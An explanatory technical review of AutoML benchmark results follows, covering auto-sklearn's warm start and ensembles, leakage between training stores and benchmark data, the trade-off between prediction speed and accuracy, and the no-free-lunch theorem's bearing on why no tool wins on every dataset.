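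An ensemble of RealMLP networks with agent-written parts ranks below AutoGluon's best-quality preset on 45 datasets that Sergazinov and colleagues selected, but above it on TabArena. They suspect that the training procedure explains the reversal. TabArena trains every configuration on eight overlapping portions of the data and averages the results, as AutoGluon does internally, while their own benchmark trains each configuration once. TabArena's ensembles could also draw on 200 configurations, compared with 100 or fewer on their benchmark. The datasets differ too, so the cause remains uncertain. The budgets on the 45 datasets also weren't matched, since AutoGluon had a four-hour limit and the RealMLP ensemble had a limit on configurations.

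The two approaches can also be combined. When Sergazinov and colleagues gave AutoGluon eight configurations with agent-written parts, its overall result improved. AutoGluon used them in its final ensemble on 43 of the 45 datasets, with an average weight of 54%.

An agent can also call AutoML tools. *LightAutoDS-Tab* (2025) combines code from a language model with several of these tools and reports better results than open-source alternatives on several Kaggle tasks. Measuring how much the tools contribute would require running the same agent with and without them, at the same total cost.

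### Datasets that the language model may have seen

A language model's training data may include a public dataset or text about it. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues, 2026) compared a group of cooperating language-model agents with AutoML tools on eleven two-class problems. On five datasets from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the agents matched or beat the tools. On six later datasets, they did much worse.

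Memorisation would explain this pattern, but so would a difference in difficulty between two such small groups. Chan and colleagues tested for memorisation in another way, by rewriting the descriptions of all 75 MLE-bench competitions so that GPT-4o would be less likely to recognise them. Its medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. But the data stayed the same, and a newer model may have memorised more.

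## Whether any design choice wins on every dataset

Turning a single component on and off in the same tool shows its effect more clearly than comparing two whole tools. Auto-sklearn lets users turn its warm start and its ensemble on or off separately, and AutoMLBench includes all four combinations.

### Warm starts

Auto-sklearn comes with a store of public datasets and the best pipeline known for each. It describes each dataset with 38 numbers, such as its row count and how evenly its classes are distributed. Given a new dataset, the tool computes the same numbers, finds the 25 stored datasets with the most similar values, and tries their pipelines first. Bayesian optimisation then continues from those results.

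A warm start should help most when time is short. If each pipeline takes 20 seconds, running the 25 stored pipelines uses 83% of a 10-minute budget but only 3.5% of a four-hour one. A search without a warm start has plenty of time to find good pipelines in four hours.

Eldeeb and colleagues compared auto-sklearn with and without the warm start, with the ensemble turned off in both cases. The table shows the number of datasets on which F1 changed by more than one percentage point.

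| Budget (minutes) | Warm start better (average gain) | Warm start worse (average loss) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 (2.9 points) | 12 (5.4 points) | 0.009 |
| 30 | 28 (3.1 points) | 15 (5.1 points) | 0.030 |
| 60 | 20 (3.3 points) | 17 (4.3 points) | 0.474 |
| 240 | 14 (7.7 points) | 20 (2.7 points) | 0.852 |

Eldeeb and colleagues write that the effect is significant only at 10 minutes. The p-value at 30 minutes is also below 0.05, but only the 10-minute result is still significant after Holm's correction for the four budgets.

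The warm start wins less often as the budget grows, but its average benefit doesn't shrink. At 10 minutes, the gains add up to 81 points and the losses to 65, a net gain of about 0.2 points per dataset. At 240 minutes, the gains add up to 108 points and the losses to 54, a net gain of about 0.5 points per dataset. More than half of the 240-minute net gain comes from one dataset, where the warm start added 31.6 points.

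A gain that large can come from the size of the dataset, because few pipelines finish on a very large one even in four hours. Eldeeb (2024), in *Empowering Machine Learning Pipelines with Automated Feature Engineering*, reports three four-hour runs of each version on CovPokElec, which has about 1.5 million rows. The warm-started version reached accuracies of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.62, and the plain version reached 0.80, 0.57 and 0.50. The warm-started version averaged about 20 percentage points higher, but its worst run scored below the plain version's best.

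### Ensembles

A search trains many models, and keeping only the best one wastes the rest. Auto-sklearn combines them by greedy ensemble selection, a method from Caruana and colleagues. The method starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the validation score of the ensemble's averaged predictions. It may add the same model more than once. Auto-sklearn makes 50 additions by default, so a model added 30 times has a weight of 60%.

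In this made-up example, three models assign the following probabilities to the correct answer in four validation cases. A prediction counts as right if that probability is above 0.5.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Model C | A and C averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Right answers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

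The method picks A first. B and C are equally accurate alone, but adding B leaves the ensemble at three right answers, while adding C brings it to four because C does well where A fails.

The ensemble helped more consistently than the warm start did. These results compare auto-sklearn with and without the ensemble, with the warm start off.

| Budget (minutes) | Ensemble better (average gain) | Ensemble worse (average loss) | p-value |
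|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 (3.9 points) | 14 (3.2 points) | 0.014 |
| 30 | 32 (3.2 points) | 11 (2.9 points) | below 0.001 |
| 60 | 25 (4.7 points) | 13 (2.6 points) | 0.003 |
| 240 | 24 (8.0 points) | 14 (3.1 points) | 0.021 |

All four results remain significant after Holm's correction. But at each budget, the ensemble lowered F1 by more than a point on 11 to 14 datasets. GCM, which has 190 rows, about 16,000 columns and 14 classes, may be one of them. In three 10-minute runs of each version, Eldeeb found accuracies of 0.58 to 0.60 with the ensemble and 0.65 to 0.79 without it. A validation set from such a small table has only a few cases per class, so greedy selection can easily choose models that scored well by chance.

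The two components also overlap in what they contribute, as the mean F1 of all four versions suggests.

| Budget (minutes) | Neither | Warm start only | Ensemble only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| 60 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| 240 | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.884 |

With the ensemble on, adding the warm start never changed the mean by more than 0.004, and the difference was significant only at 10 minutes. With the warm start on, adding the ensemble raised the mean at every budget, but the gain at 30 minutes was not significant (p = 0.152). A developer who tested the ensemble only at 30 minutes with the warm start on could have concluded that it made no difference.

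### Rules for when each choice helps

If dataset properties could predict when a component hurts, a tool could switch it off in those cases. The decision trees that Eldeeb and colleagues fitted for this purpose, mentioned earlier, produce rules of this kind:

- On noisy data in which the rarest class makes up less than 27% of the rows, use the warm start if the table has fewer than 845 columns and skip it if the table has more.
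- If the average correlation between columns is above 0.13 and the correlations vary widely, use the ensemble only if at least one pair of columns is almost perfectly correlated.

The limit of 845 columns rests on little evidence. Only 18 of the 100 datasets have more columns than that, and six of those 18 have fewer than 100 rows. With 42 properties and up to 99 possible cut-offs for each, there can be about 4,000 candidates for the first split, so some will fit well by chance. A tree of depth 4 can also divide the datasets into 16 groups of about six each.

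The tree's training labels are also noisy. On sonar, a dataset with 208 rows, Eldeeb found that six runs of auto-sklearn chose five different classifiers, so whether the warm start "helped" on such a dataset may depend on the run. A fairer test would fit the rules on 90 datasets, check them on the other ten, and repeat this until every dataset had been held out. Overlapping datasets, such as CovPokElec and the poker data, would have to stay in the same group.

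### Overlap between warm-start data and benchmark data

A warm start can also look better in a benchmark than it would on a user's data. If a benchmark dataset is also in auto-sklearn's store, the lookup finds a perfect match and returns the best pipeline that earlier searches found for it. The tool then benefits from computing done before its time budget began.

AutoMLBench's datasets all come from OpenML, which also supplied auto-sklearn's store, and Eldeeb and colleagues don't mention removing any overlap. Leakage may therefore explain part of the warm start's advantage at 10 minutes. Near copies are another risk, because CovPokElec combines three well-known datasets, any of which could be in the store.

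Gijsbers and colleagues could block known datasets by name for auto-sklearn, as described earlier, but not for auto-sklearn 2, which replaces the lookup with a fixed portfolio of pipelines. Its developers built the portfolio greedily from results on hundreds of datasets, so every dataset influenced which ones they included. The tool also uses a model trained on earlier results to choose how to validate pipelines and divide the time.

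Removing one benchmark dataset's influence on Auto-sklearn 2 would require rebuilding its portfolio and second model without that dataset. A clean test on all of AMLB's classification tasks would take 71 such rebuilds, which Gijsbers and colleagues considered infeasible. They left Auto-sklearn 2 out of their main rankings for this reason, so its absence is not evidence that it performs badly.

### Accuracy against prediction speed

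Ensembles improve accuracy but slow down predictions, because every model in the ensemble has to process each new row. Suppose a stacked ensemble has two layers of ten models, and each model consists of eight copies trained on different parts of the data. Each prediction then needs 160 model evaluations. If each evaluation takes one millisecond and they run one after another, a million predictions take about 44 hours, compared with about 17 minutes for a single model that needs one evaluation per prediction.

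Gijsbers and colleagues measured the prediction speed of the tools' one-hour models, both on single rows in memory and on batches of 10,000 rows from disk. Speeds differed by several orders of magnitude. AutoGluon's best-quality preset was usually the most accurate but extremely slow, while FLAML's models were very fast. H2O AutoML and AutoGluon's preset with limited prediction time were fast even though both build ensembles.

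The most accurate tools were generally slower, but some tools were both slower and less accurate than a rival. A user can rule those out without deciding how much speed matters. A company can accept a slow model for predicting next month's sales overnight, but a payment service needs a fast one to check each card transaction for fraud.

A requirement for fast predictions would remove most of AutoGluon's lead. In the 60-minute ranking by Campero Jurado and colleagues, AutoGluon's best-quality preset is 3.16 ranks ahead of LightAutoML, the closest rival tool. Its preset with limited prediction time is only 0.53 ranks ahead, which is not significant under the Nemenyi test.

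### The no-free-lunch theorem

Researchers often explain the lack of a universal winner with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Under this theorem, if all possible problems count equally, every learning algorithm has the same average accuracy on cases it hasn't seen.

For example, suppose a bank records whether each customer has a job and whether they own a home, which gives four kinds of customer. It has seen three kinds, and all of those customers repaid their loans. The fourth kind could either repay or default. A learner that continues the pattern predicts repayment, while one that reverses it predicts default. If the two possible outcomes are weighted equally, each learner is right about the fourth kind half the time.

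The same happens with more unseen cases. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with three yes/no columns, which make eight kinds of case. If the training data cover six of them, there are four ways to label the other two. Any learner gets both right under one of these labelings, one right under two of them, and neither right under the fourth.

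In general, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all ways to label the cases with two classes, and let $\text{err}(A, f)$ be the share of unseen cases that learner $A$ gets wrong when the true labelling is $f$. Then for every learner

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \text{err}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The proof relies on the fact that the learner's prediction for an unseen case can depend only on the training labels. Exactly half of the labellings that agree with those labels give the unseen case one class and half give it the other, so any prediction is right in half of them.

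AutoML relies on validation scores, but the No Free Lunch theorem implies that, averaged over all possible problems, picking the algorithm with the worst validation score works as well as picking the one with the best. Wolpert (2020) calls the first strategy "anti-cross-validation" in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*

### Why the theorem doesn't explain benchmark results

The theorem depends on counting all labellings equally, and most labellings are random noise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Under that assumption, the next unseen kind of customer has a 50% chance of defaulting, however many customers the bank has seen. They argue that anyone who claims all algorithms are equally good has to justify this assumption, and that Wolpert hasn't done so.

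Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested the assumption on real data using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. Random data have no pattern that a program could use to shorten them. At most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of all $n$-bit strings can be shortened by $k$ bits or more. For 1,000 random yes/no labels, the chance of saving even 21 bits is less than one in a million.

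A model that predicts well can compress labels, because a label to which it gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in each of 10,000 rows, the labels take about 1,520 bits instead of 10,000. If storing the model takes another 5,000 bits, the total is still only about 6,520.

Goldblum and colleagues applied this method to tables from OpenML, using small neural networks. On most of the tables, the labels took up much less space than random labels would. They also turned tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, with one pixel per column. Networks designed for photographs still predicted well when trained on these images. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real datasets from very different fields tend towards simple patterns, and that neural networks do too.

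Benchmark results also contradict the theorem's assumption. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason the mean ranks of all algorithms should converge as a benchmark grows. They would converge if the datasets were random draws from all possible problems. With about a dozen equally good entries and 104 tasks, every mean rank should then be close to 6.5, with a standard error of about 0.3. AutoGluon's mean rank at 60 minutes is 2.52, more than ten standard errors below 6.5.

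Wolpert doesn't claim that real problems are uniformly distributed. His main point is that an algorithm's expected error depends on how well it matches the problems it will face:

$$\sum_{f} P(f)\,\text{err}(A, f)$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$. If the bank's pattern continues with a probability of 0.9, the learner that follows it is wrong 10% of the time and the one that reverses it is wrong 90% of the time. Wolpert adds that showing $P$ isn't uniform doesn't reveal which algorithm to use. This is a fair reply to Goldblum and colleagues, whose evidence explains why learning works at all but can't determine whether AutoGluon or FLAML suits a given table.

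A weaker version of the theorem needs no assumption about probabilities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that for every algorithm that uses only data, there is a problem on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others, and no bias suits every problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly concludes that an algorithm can be justified relative to a chosen bias, but that no bias has an absolute justification.

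Every tool, including AutoGluon, fails on some possible problem. To construct one, a person could run the tool and then give every unseen case the opposite of the predicted label. No one would collect a dataset like that, so this result has little to do with why AutoGluon loses on some benchmark datasets. Limited time, small validation sets and missing model types are more plausible reasons for its losses in AMLB and AutoMLBench.

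### How a tool can lead without always winning

In AutoMLBench, no tool was best on all 100 datasets. Even Recipe, the weakest tool overall, beat full auto-sklearn on two datasets in the 10-minute runs. AutoGluon leads most averages in AMLB but loses to other tools on some kinds of dataset.

AutoGluon's mean rank of 2.52 is consistent with both findings. A tool that won on every dataset would have a mean rank of 1, so on average 1.52 entries finished ahead of AutoGluon. Some of those entries were other AutoGluon presets, so the average number of rival tools ahead of it was lower. A tool that usually wins but occasionally does very badly could have the same mean rank as one that always comes second or third. A user would need the results on each dataset to distinguish the two.

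### Choosing a tool for each dataset

If no choice is always best, picking the right one for each dataset could beat any fixed choice. AutoMLBench's counts give a rough upper limit on the gain. With a 240-minute budget, a perfect rule that turned auto-sklearn's ensemble off on exactly the datasets where it hurts would avoid 14 losses averaging 3.1 points. This would raise the mean F1 over 99 datasets by about 0.4 points. The same calculation for the warm start gives 0.5 to 0.8 points, depending on the budget, which is more than the warm start's average benefit at budgets of up to 60 minutes. A real rule would gain less because some of the losses are noise.

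An imperfect rule can easily do harm. At 240 minutes, wrongly turning the ensemble off costs an average of 8.0 points on a dataset where it helps. If the rule is right with probability $q$ when it turns the ensemble off, leaving aside datasets where it makes no difference, it pays off only if

$$3.1\,q > 8.0\,(1-q)$$

which requires $q > 0.72$. For the warm start at 10 minutes the losses are larger than the gains, so a rule for turning it off would need to be right only 35% of the time. Picking datasets at random would be right 30% of the time, so even a slightly informative rule could help.

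At least one rival tool beat AutoGluon on six small, balanced two-class datasets in AMLB. Choosing the best rival on each instead of AutoGluon would have raised the average AUC by 0.012. Most of that gain comes from two datasets, madeline and philippine, and the figure is somewhat too high because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

A user can also run several tools and compare them on the same held-out rows. This works better on large tables. For a choice among $M$ models using $n$ held-out rows, Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model's true error exceeds its held-out error by no more than

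$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With two tools, 1,000 rows and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 5.1 percentage points. Comparing ten tools raises it only to 5.9, while using 20,000 rows lowers the two-tool limit to 1.2. Even for 100 million models and 20,000 rows, this formula gives a limit of 2.4 points, and Goldblum and colleagues give a looser figure of 3.4. The limit is pessimistic because it ignores that all the models are tested on the same rows. Still, on a table with a few hundred rows, differences between good tools are usually too small for this method to detect.

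A user who tries several tools also has to divide the time between them, for example by running four tools for an hour each instead of one for four hours. This would usually reduce accuracy only slightly, since most tools in AMLB did only slightly better with four hours than with one.

Combining models can remove the need to choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues combined GoogLeNet, an image model that does better on small datasets, with a vision transformer, which does better on large ones. They took a weighted average of the two models' outputs, learning the weights from the data with a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combination did well on both small and large datasets. AutoGluon applies a similar idea to tables, giving more weight to the types of model that do well on the given dataset. Combining models may be why AutoGluon leads on average, but it is also why its most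 accurate preset predicts so slowly.
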